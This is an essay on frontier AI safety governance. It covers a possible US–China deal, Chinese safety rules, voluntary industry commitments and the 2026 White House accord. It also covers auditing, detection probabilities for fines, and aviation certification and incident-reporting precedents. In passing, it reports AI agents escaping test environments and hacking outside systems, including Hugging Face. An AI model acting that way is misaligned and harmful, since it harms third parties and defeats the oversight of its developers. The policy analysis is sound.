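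Amodei wants to hold talks with China while continuing to control exports of advanced technology, but this combination may be hard to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. In the payoff example, suppose a deal that freezes the present order is worth 7 to the United States and 2 to China. China would refuse, since an unrestrained race gives it 3. Salib proposes that the United States be ready to threaten to restrict trade with China, which would make the race less attractive, as the penalty does in the company example. But no court has authority over both countries, so each would have to judge the other's conduct and impose the penalty itself, and China could respond with its own restrictions.

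### What Chinese authorities and developers have adopted

The argument that China would ignore any safety practice overlooks what it already requires. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that can influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In the United States, by contrast, the federal testing agreements are voluntary. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe several further steps:

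- **Technical standard.** A recommended national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk and gives specific criteria for tests before release.
- **Risk framework.** Non-binding guidance, updated in September 2025, includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the dangers of AI.
- **Emergency guidelines.** Also from September 2025, these divide security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.
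- **Company commitments.** Seventeen developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and five others joined an updated version the next July.
- **Model framework.** The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" that call for stronger protection and "red lines" that can halt development or release.

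Much of this has a different purpose from the cyberattack test. The compulsory assessment checks whether a model upholds "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend that regulators make evaluations of catastrophic risk compulsory and require each frontier developer to have a safety framework.

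There are also signs of Chinese interest in the test itself. A Chinese research institute with government ties evaluated fifteen code-writing models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu and judged two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results. An American developer deciding whether to hold back a model therefore cannot tell how careful its Chinese competitor has been, and this uncertainty may affect the decision as much as any real difference in caution.

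A common test could be easier to introduce in China than in the United States, because China's registration system already gives officials a point before release when they can require it. Agreeing on what to measure and trusting the result would be harder, partly because neither government is likely to show the other exactly how well its best models can hack.

### Agreements between governments

Governments have started with smaller forms of cooperation. In September 2026, the White House announced a US–Chinese hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline avoids most of the collective action problem because neither side has to slow down to use it, and both benefit if a warning stops an attack from spreading.

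On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman asked the Security Council for national and international standards. OpenAI has also urged the US government to lead a global effort to set standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Stan. A US-led standard could come sooner than one that every country helps to write, and would apply directly to most of the leading developers. But other governments might reasonably suspect that it would suit American companies, and China has little reason to adopt a rule written by its main competitor. Including more countries in the drafting may lead more of them to accept the standard, but it will take longer.

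Even inside the United States, companies have not secured the government backing that could change their payoffs. Stan reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now plan to set up their own body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms. It would reportedly set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not yet said how it would enforce these standards, and a body that cannot impose an expected penalty above 2 would leave the original dilemma in place.

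### Excuse or real constraint

Others share Hanley and Rao's suspicion that companies use competition as an excuse to do what they already want. Anthropic's own documents offer some support for this. When the company dropped its pledge, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". Nine months later it delayed a model on its own, and its shares rose. Companies also help create the race they complain about by recruiting one another's staff and promising investors rapid growth.

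Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of two competitors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. They have an interest in saying so, but delaying alone does put a company at a disadvantage, and the strongest protections may be more than any single company can provide.

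Anthropic's latest proposals give a rough idea of how much competition limits its caution. Amodei suggests that everyone should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. The company may want to start with a short trial. But if it believes the longer wait is right and would accept it under a common rule, the difference is roughly the extra delay it thinks it cannot risk alone. Competition would then explain much of the missing caution, but it would not excuse a company from waiting at least 14 days.

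A better way to tell whether competition really constrains a company or is just an excuse is to look at how the company responds to rules that would bind everyone. A developer held back only by its rivals should welcome an enforceable cyberattack test, since the rule would raise its payoff from 3 to 6. One that opposes both the rule and the voluntary test probably never wanted to test. Support is harder to interpret, because a company may back a rule that hurts its competitors more. GovAI thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was lobbying less for regulation than its own argument implied it should. Anthropic has since called for binding law and for a lower compute threshold, which it expects to affect it more than most rivals. This makes its claim that competition constrains it more believable than if it had only asked for rules it already meets.

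## Checking that companies keep to what they signed

A penalty deters a company only if somebody is likely to notice the offence. Frontier developers have signed several sets of safety promises since 2023, and the first set made nobody responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Researchers have had to judge this from public documents.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised to test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other commitments covered labelling AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI to address major social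 problems.

The original text applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current best. A company that always released the second-best model could have skipped every test without breaking the agreement. The September version instead applied to models more powerful overall than the company's own current best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text. They gave a company a point only if documents it had published about itself by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The average score across the 16 companies was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places.

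The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, so all the points came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the zeros are weak evidence that a company broke its commitment. Companies have good reason not to publish how they guard their weights, and only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Several signatories also mostly use other companies' models.

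The scores therefore measure what an outsider can confirm, which may be less than what the companies did. But a promise that outsiders cannot confirm does little to reassure a rival deciding whether to hold back its own model. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since OpenAI might have hired red teams anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show compliance, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months.

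At the next round of promises, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below them. This commitment is close to the hold in the cyberattack test and, on paper, stronger than any from 2023. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks, which is easy to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to Zhang and colleagues.

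Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks that did appear a median score of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and it is hard to show that a company has crossed a threshold it never stated. Internal supervision was weak too. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

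### Two agreements from 2026

Companies signed up to two more agreements in the autumn of 2026, one in Washington and one in Britain, but neither has a stated penalty for breaking it.

| Agreement | Companies | Who checks | Stated consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | Nobody in particular, though anyone can see whether a framework is public | None |
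| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI | Nobody named | None |

President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

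1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact that refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

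The accord addresses real weaknesses, since most safety frameworks scored badly on internal audit and board oversight, among other areas. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team is not enough by itself, and a board committee that hears from the team directly might have made a difference.

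The third layer has a serious gap because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company's only control against cyberattacks is a set of forty easy puzzles. An honest auditor could confirm that the company ran all forty and recorded the scores correctly, and the company would pass.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company may therefore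 hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is meant to check. This could be useful if the company lets the auditor comment on a draft of the standards. There is no deadline for finishing the first audit.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told developers in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". LaCasse notes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines.

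Consumer law may offer a way to hold companies to what they signed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include one that publicly promises an outside audit and never gets one. Trump left the FTC out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. But its chairman helps to lead the AI task force, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*, so FTC enforcement is not far-fetched.

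The Dumfries House Principles are much more general. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September, followed by confidential talks. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that they are meant to offer human values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The ten principles include, according to LaCasse, building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keeping humans in control.

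It is unclear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse calls them signatories and adds that it is uncertain how binding the principles are. The Ditchley Foundation refers to participants who contributed to the text, and The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" the companies. A developer that skipped the cyberattack test could argue that its model was safe by design for some other reason, so people might never agree that it had broken a principle. The president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the text but said it was up to engineers to put it into practice, with clear accountability at each stage and continued testing.

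### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a body that would do some of this work. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to set standards for frontier AI and test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator, rather than proposing a new federal agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

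The fullest account of why the version with federal oversight failed is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article relaying reporting by The Information. 李 writes that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got more involved. Days after the article appeared, Zuckerberg and Huang both signed the accord, which asks for outside audits but has no regulator to enforce it.

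The planned body would work on pre-release tests, incident reports and auditors' qualifications. It would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, which could make the biggest difference. The Seoul commitments required companies to set thresholds but didn't specify any. A common text could specify how many of the forty puzzles are too many.

The working group has not yet decided whether the body should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does so, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The body's membership is also undecided. Meta and many open-weight developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, but they could later if their models cross a threshold that the body would set.

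According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, about becoming the body's chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR already evaluates two of the three founding companies, so if Barnes advised the body on requirements for auditors, she would be helping to set the rules for her own organisation.

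The biggest open question is what the Standards Authority could do to a company that ignored it. FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from the law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves most of its rules. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. The three AI companies have copied FINRA's private structure without this legal backing, and Stan notes that they have not set out any enforcement powers. A developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models.

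Customers might supply some of the missing force. If banks, insurers and government departments bought only certified models, losing the certificate would be expensive.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of the beginning of December, it had not launched.

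### Expertise or a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to these companies writing them. Economists call this problem regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

Capture can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the Standards Authority makes every developer run the cyberattack test on a replica of a company network, which costs $5 million per model. For each model, a founding company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.05% of that revenue, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10%. The engineers who wrote the rule may have chosen the replica because it is the better test, but the rule would still protect their employers from competition.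 李 reports that people in the industry worry about this for open-weight developers in particular, who might have to follow standards they had no part in writing.

Gomez has an interest too. Cohere's safety framework got the lowest score of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues graded, so a demanding standard would probably require more changes from Cohere than from Anthropic or OpenAI. That is a reason to question his motives, but not to discount his argument about who gets a seat.

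The case for letting the industry do the work rests on skill, money and speed. Most of the people who best understand how to draw out a new model's hacking ability work for the companies that build such models. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract top specialists and pay for the computing for large-scale tests. The body could also revise a test in weeks, whereas an ISO standard takes about three years.

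But auditors can draw on industry expertise without being controlled by the industry. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also call for private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone have the capacity to do the job. They propose that a non-profit "auditor of auditors" oversee these auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. The government would have the final say over the non-profit's standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Until then, American accountants had largely supervised themselves.

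On that evidence, the three companies would do best to treat the Standards Authority as a temporary arrangement. It could draft the tests now, with start-ups and open-weight developers on its committees and fees based on revenue, then hand final approval to a public body once one exists. It would have to do this within the limits antitrust law sets for any standards body. Outsiders could also check whose models its tests have stopped or delayed. If those include a founding company's model, it would be much harder to dismiss the tests as a cartel's way of blocking newcomers.

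### What an audit needs

Whoever writes the standard, somebody has to check whether the company follows it. In the cyberattack example, the developer says that it gave its model twenty attempts at each puzzle, that the model solved 28 puzzles, and that the released version is the one it tested. An auditor cannot verify any of these claims from the company's summary alone.

An auditor most obviously needs **access** to the test logs, the model and the people who ran the test. Brundage and colleagues would add records of how the company trained the model, divides its computing power and makes decisions. A company can protect its secrets by showing some material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

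**Independence** is harder to secure, because the company usually chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one next time. Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. Such moves are common. By the time *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, came out, one of its thirteen writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

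Competent auditors are scarce because an audit may need specialists in model testing, computer security and corporate governance, and few organisations employ all three. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which helps it compare them, but if its methods miss a kind of problem, both companies' audits will probably miss it.

A criterion defines what counts as a pass. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be free to choose their own measures instead of only confirming those the company selected. The accord that the companies signed does not give its auditors this right. Until the industry agrees on a passing score for the cyberattack test, an auditor can report that the model solved 28 puzzles but not whether 28 is low enough to pass.

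**A right to publish** keeps the findings from being withheld. The public may get only a shortened report, but the board, and sometimes a regulator, should get the full version. Findings also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models, so they want a new review after every major release or serious incident.

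Their paper ranks audits on four levels by how much an outsider can rely on the result. The first level matches the best of present practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. The second uses more confidential information and relies less on the company's word, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Even a very good audit today therefore depends on some honesty from the company.

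The paper has more than forty authors, some of them from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies followed its advice. Its comparison with other industries is still sound, because companies routinely show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse an audit altogether.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

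Two developers have gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

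OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Using four assessors makes it less likely that all of them miss the same problem, but an agreed scope can leave gaps between them. If one assessor examines the cyberattack test and another examines how OpenAI monitors its models in use, neither may check whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. Anthropic's broader access suits such questions better but depends heavily on the judgement of six people from one organisation.

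METR's first reports from inside Anthropic show both the value and the limits of the arrangement. In its review of the company's risk report, METR said that examples withheld from the public had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Readers could not see the examples, but they learned that the public evidence made the monitoring look better than it was. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and publishing the material could even worsen the race, but the redactions leave outsiders to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

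Both arrangements are also voluntary, unlike bank supervision, so METR remains inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants it there. A company that removed its assessors would get bad publicity, perhaps a lot of it. But it would be most tempted to remove them when they were about to report something that would look even worse.

### Legal enforcement in Europe and the United States

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that sign the code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

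The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can punish a developer for a badly tested product but not for what the model does during the test.

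California relies more on what companies say about themselves. Under its law, SB 53, large developers design their own precautions but must publish a framework and can be penalized for not following it. Ziosi and coauthors call this approach "trust but verify" and defend it as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which rules work best. They also think California must strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

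Enforcing companies' own promises puts companies that make clear promises at a disadvantage. A developer whose framework promises to hold a model back if it solves more than 30 puzzles plainly breaks that rule by releasing one that solves 31. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" could release the same model and probably not break its promise. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Unless the state demands a minimum level of detail, a company's lawyers have good reason to keep its framework vague.

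People who suffer harm can also go to court. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face. The plaintiffs accuse the company of breaking a California law against computer intrusion and argue that it is no defense that the agents acted on their own. Plaintiffs in such a case can obtain internal documents that no voluntary auditor would see, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

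Trump opposes new federal legislation, and Congress has not agreed on any. Bill Gates asked Congress in early December to create a separate regulator for AI. Until Congress does, American developers face a voluntary accord in Washington and penalties that vary by state.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose the law sets a fine of 5 for skipping the cyberattack test. In the payoff example, a company whose rival tests gains 2 by skipping. If p is the chance that the company gets caught and fined, the expected fine is 5p, and skipping stops paying only when

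5p > 2, or p > 0.4

The fine deters companies only if the regulator catches more than 40% of offenders. At 30%, the expected fine is 1.5, which is less than the 2 a company saves by skipping the test, so a company that cares only about its payoff will skip the test and risk the fine.

The same calculation can be used to roughly compare the real laws. At $10 million a point, as before, the company gains $20 million by skipping. The table is for a single violation by a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover, and it counts a euro as a dollar.

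| Maximum fine | In points | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 0.1 | Not even certain detection is enough |
| New York, $3 million | 0.3 | Not even certain detection is enough |
| The fine in the example, $50 million | 5 | Over 40% |
| European Union, 3% of turnover ($300 million) | 30 | Over 7% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the states, because fines can add up over several violations and a company that breaks the law may also lose customers or face lawsuits. The European figure also overstates the likely penalty, since regulators rarely impose the maximum. But the gap is so wide that California and New York will have to depend mainly on publicity and the courts. The Commission could deter a large developer even if it caught only one offender in ten.

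An inspection leads to a fine only if the regulator also notices the violation and proves it. Suppose a regulator inspects 60% of new models, notices a skipped test in 90% of those cases and proves it in 70% of the cases it notices. The chance of a fine for skipping a test is then 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 38%, which is just too low. The regulator could inspect more models or write the requirement more clearly. If clearer wording let it prove 80% of the cases it notices, the chance would rise to about 43% without more inspections.

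A careful cheat would run the test badly rather than skip it, for example by giving the model one attempt at each puzzle instead of twenty, and file a report that looks complete. Suppose this gains the company 1.5, compared with 2 for skipping the test, and the regulator notices one such case in five. If the fine is 5, the company expects to lose 1 on average, so running the test badly is still profitable, even if the regulator is very good at catching companies that skip it. The chance of detection has to rise above 30% to make this unprofitable, and that probably requires someone who can read the original logs and talk to the people who ran the test.

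## How aviation arrived at common safety rules

Airlines and aircraft makers compete hard, yet an airliner registered in Brazil can carry passengers to Japan without passing a second set of safety tests there. The rules that make this possible took decades and many deaths to develop. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins puts the death toll of civilian flying since it began at about 185,000, but describes the recent risk on American airlines as almost zero. The obstacles to progress included countries that wanted their own rules, failures too rare to measure, companies with reasons to hide the causes of accidents, and staff who kept quiet about their mistakes.

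### Joining without accepting every rule

The Second World War left behind a large network of air routes, but political and technical obstacles made it hard to use in peacetime. In 1944 the United States invited 55 states to a conference in Chicago. Of the 54 that came, 52 had signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, commonly called the Chicago Convention, by 7 December. The convention led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which formally began on 4 April 1947. According to ICAO, it now has 193 member states and more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

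A new standard typically takes ICAO about two years. According to the Polish Civil Aviation Authority, the organisation's Council of 36 states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, so no single country can block one.

A country that disagrees with an ICAO standard can remain a member and file a "difference". ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* explains that Article 38 of the Convention requires states to notify ICAO immediately when their rules differ from a standard, but not when they differ from a recommended practice. Each notice states how the national rule differs, and ICAO has a category for stricter rules. If a standard required ten hours' rest between flights, a country that required nine would file a difference, and so would one that required eleven.

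Article 33, which Sofema Aviation Services quotes in full, obliges states to recognise one another's certificates, but only if the rules behind them meet the international minimum. A country with lax rules therefore risks having its aircraft and pilots turned away abroad.

The system still depends on governments to report honestly and to have enough trained staff. ICAO cannot fine a state or ground its airlines. In a paper for ICAO's 41st Assembly, the United States reported that countries around the world were struggling to meet the start dates of some standards. Changing a published date takes another formal amendment.

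### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its maker must convince a national authority that the design is safe. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) links the severity of a failure to how often it may happen:

| Failure | Possible effect | Highest acceptable rate, roughly |
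|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from some rough arithmetic. In the 1960s, British officials working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that a tenth of them came from faults in the design of aircraft systems. They wanted the new aircraft to do better than

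10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

for all such faults together. Analysing every possible fault to check this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The tenth and the hundred were rough assumptions, but the officials started from a real accident rate. Frontier developers could agree on equally rough assumptions, but they have no comparable record of severe accidents to base them on.

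Nobody can confirm such a low rate by flying. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to complete a billion hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts, multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. AI developers can do the same for their safeguards in a safety case.

The FAA counts several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however reliable the part. A favourable calculation doesn't guarantee approval, because the FAA treats calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement.

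### Methods that the industry writes

Software doesn't wear out, so a manufacturer cannot calculate its failure rate as it would for a pump. Testing every state of a complex program may also be impossible. The FAA therefore accepts evidence that the developers worked carefully enough to find and correct their errors, and it expects more rigour where an error would do more harm.

Companies usually meet the legal requirements for airborne software by following DO-178C, a standard that the non-profit RTCA wrote with the industry and its European counterpart and published in December 2011. It sets objectives for planning, writing and checking software, describes activities that meet them, and lists the evidence a company should keep. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting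 the requirements. A company may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C it must follow the standard in every applicable respect. Europe has almost the same arrangement, but *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, adds that any alternative must be equally safe and needs the agency's approval.

In this way the industry supplies the expertise, but a public authority decides whether the result is good enough. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would also have industry expertise, but no public authority would judge its work.

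The FAA also doesn't force every company to change its methods when a new version of the standard comes out. A company that used the previous version, DO-178B, may keep using it on new projects if its process has no known deficiencies and meets several other conditions, but it may not claim to satisfy the newer standard. This works well for a standard that changes slowly. DO-178B had been in place for 19 years when its successor appeared, whereas a cyberattack test that old would be useless.

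Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety documentation for frontier AI that draws partly on approaches to liability in aviation software. Such records could show whether a developer had been careless. They would be less useful for predicting what a model will do, because its behaviour comes largely from training and not from instructions that an engineer can check line by line.

### Investigators who do not assign blame

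After a crash, the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union each have a reason to blame someone else. ICAO's rules on investigations, which date from 1951, therefore make preventing further accidents the only purpose of an investigation. Questions of who was to blame and who should pay are left to other proceedings.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline, but it cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. Victims can still sue for damages, and courts may admit the facts that the board's investigators collected. Federal law bars the use of the board's final report in these lawsuits, including its opinion on the cause.

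The findings also reach countries not involved in the accident. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists investigation reports among the sources of its work on new standards.

Air crash investigators usually have wreckage and flight recorders to work with. The evidence of an AI incident may exist only in logs on the developer's own computers, and the developer may not know that anything happened. Anthropic did not discover that its models had broken into outside systems until it searched old transcripts. An AI investigator would need the right to see such logs and a rule requiring companies to keep them.

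### Reports that go to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation revealed a lack of information sharing, and the FAA responded with a voluntary reporting programme.

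The reporting programme that began in April 1975 had an obvious weakness because it asked pilots to admit their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. That August, the FAA arranged for NASA, which does not license or punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt without keeping a copy. It then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still put the violation on record, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

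- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

A pilot who strays onto the wrong taxiway and reports it that week will probably avoid a penalty, but reporting does not protect a pilot who knowingly flies an unsafe aircraft. Reports of crimes and accidents go to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

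The FAA says NASA has never broken a reporter's confidentiality. The reports are still a poor guide to how common a mistake is, because pilots often file them to protect themselves and so have more reason to report some mistakes than others.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

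Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, partly because it wrongly assumed that pilots would correct the problem within seconds. The FAA allows major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and its ban on single failures does not apply to them.

The FAA was in a poor position to catch the error. It had long delegated some of its checking to manufacturers' employees, and had delegated more over the years. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys of the employees who represented the FAA, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The 96% figure gives a cabin fitting the same weight as a flight-control part, so it does not show how much of the important work Boeing did. The survey results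 are more worrying, because delegated checking is useful only if the checkers can withhold approval.

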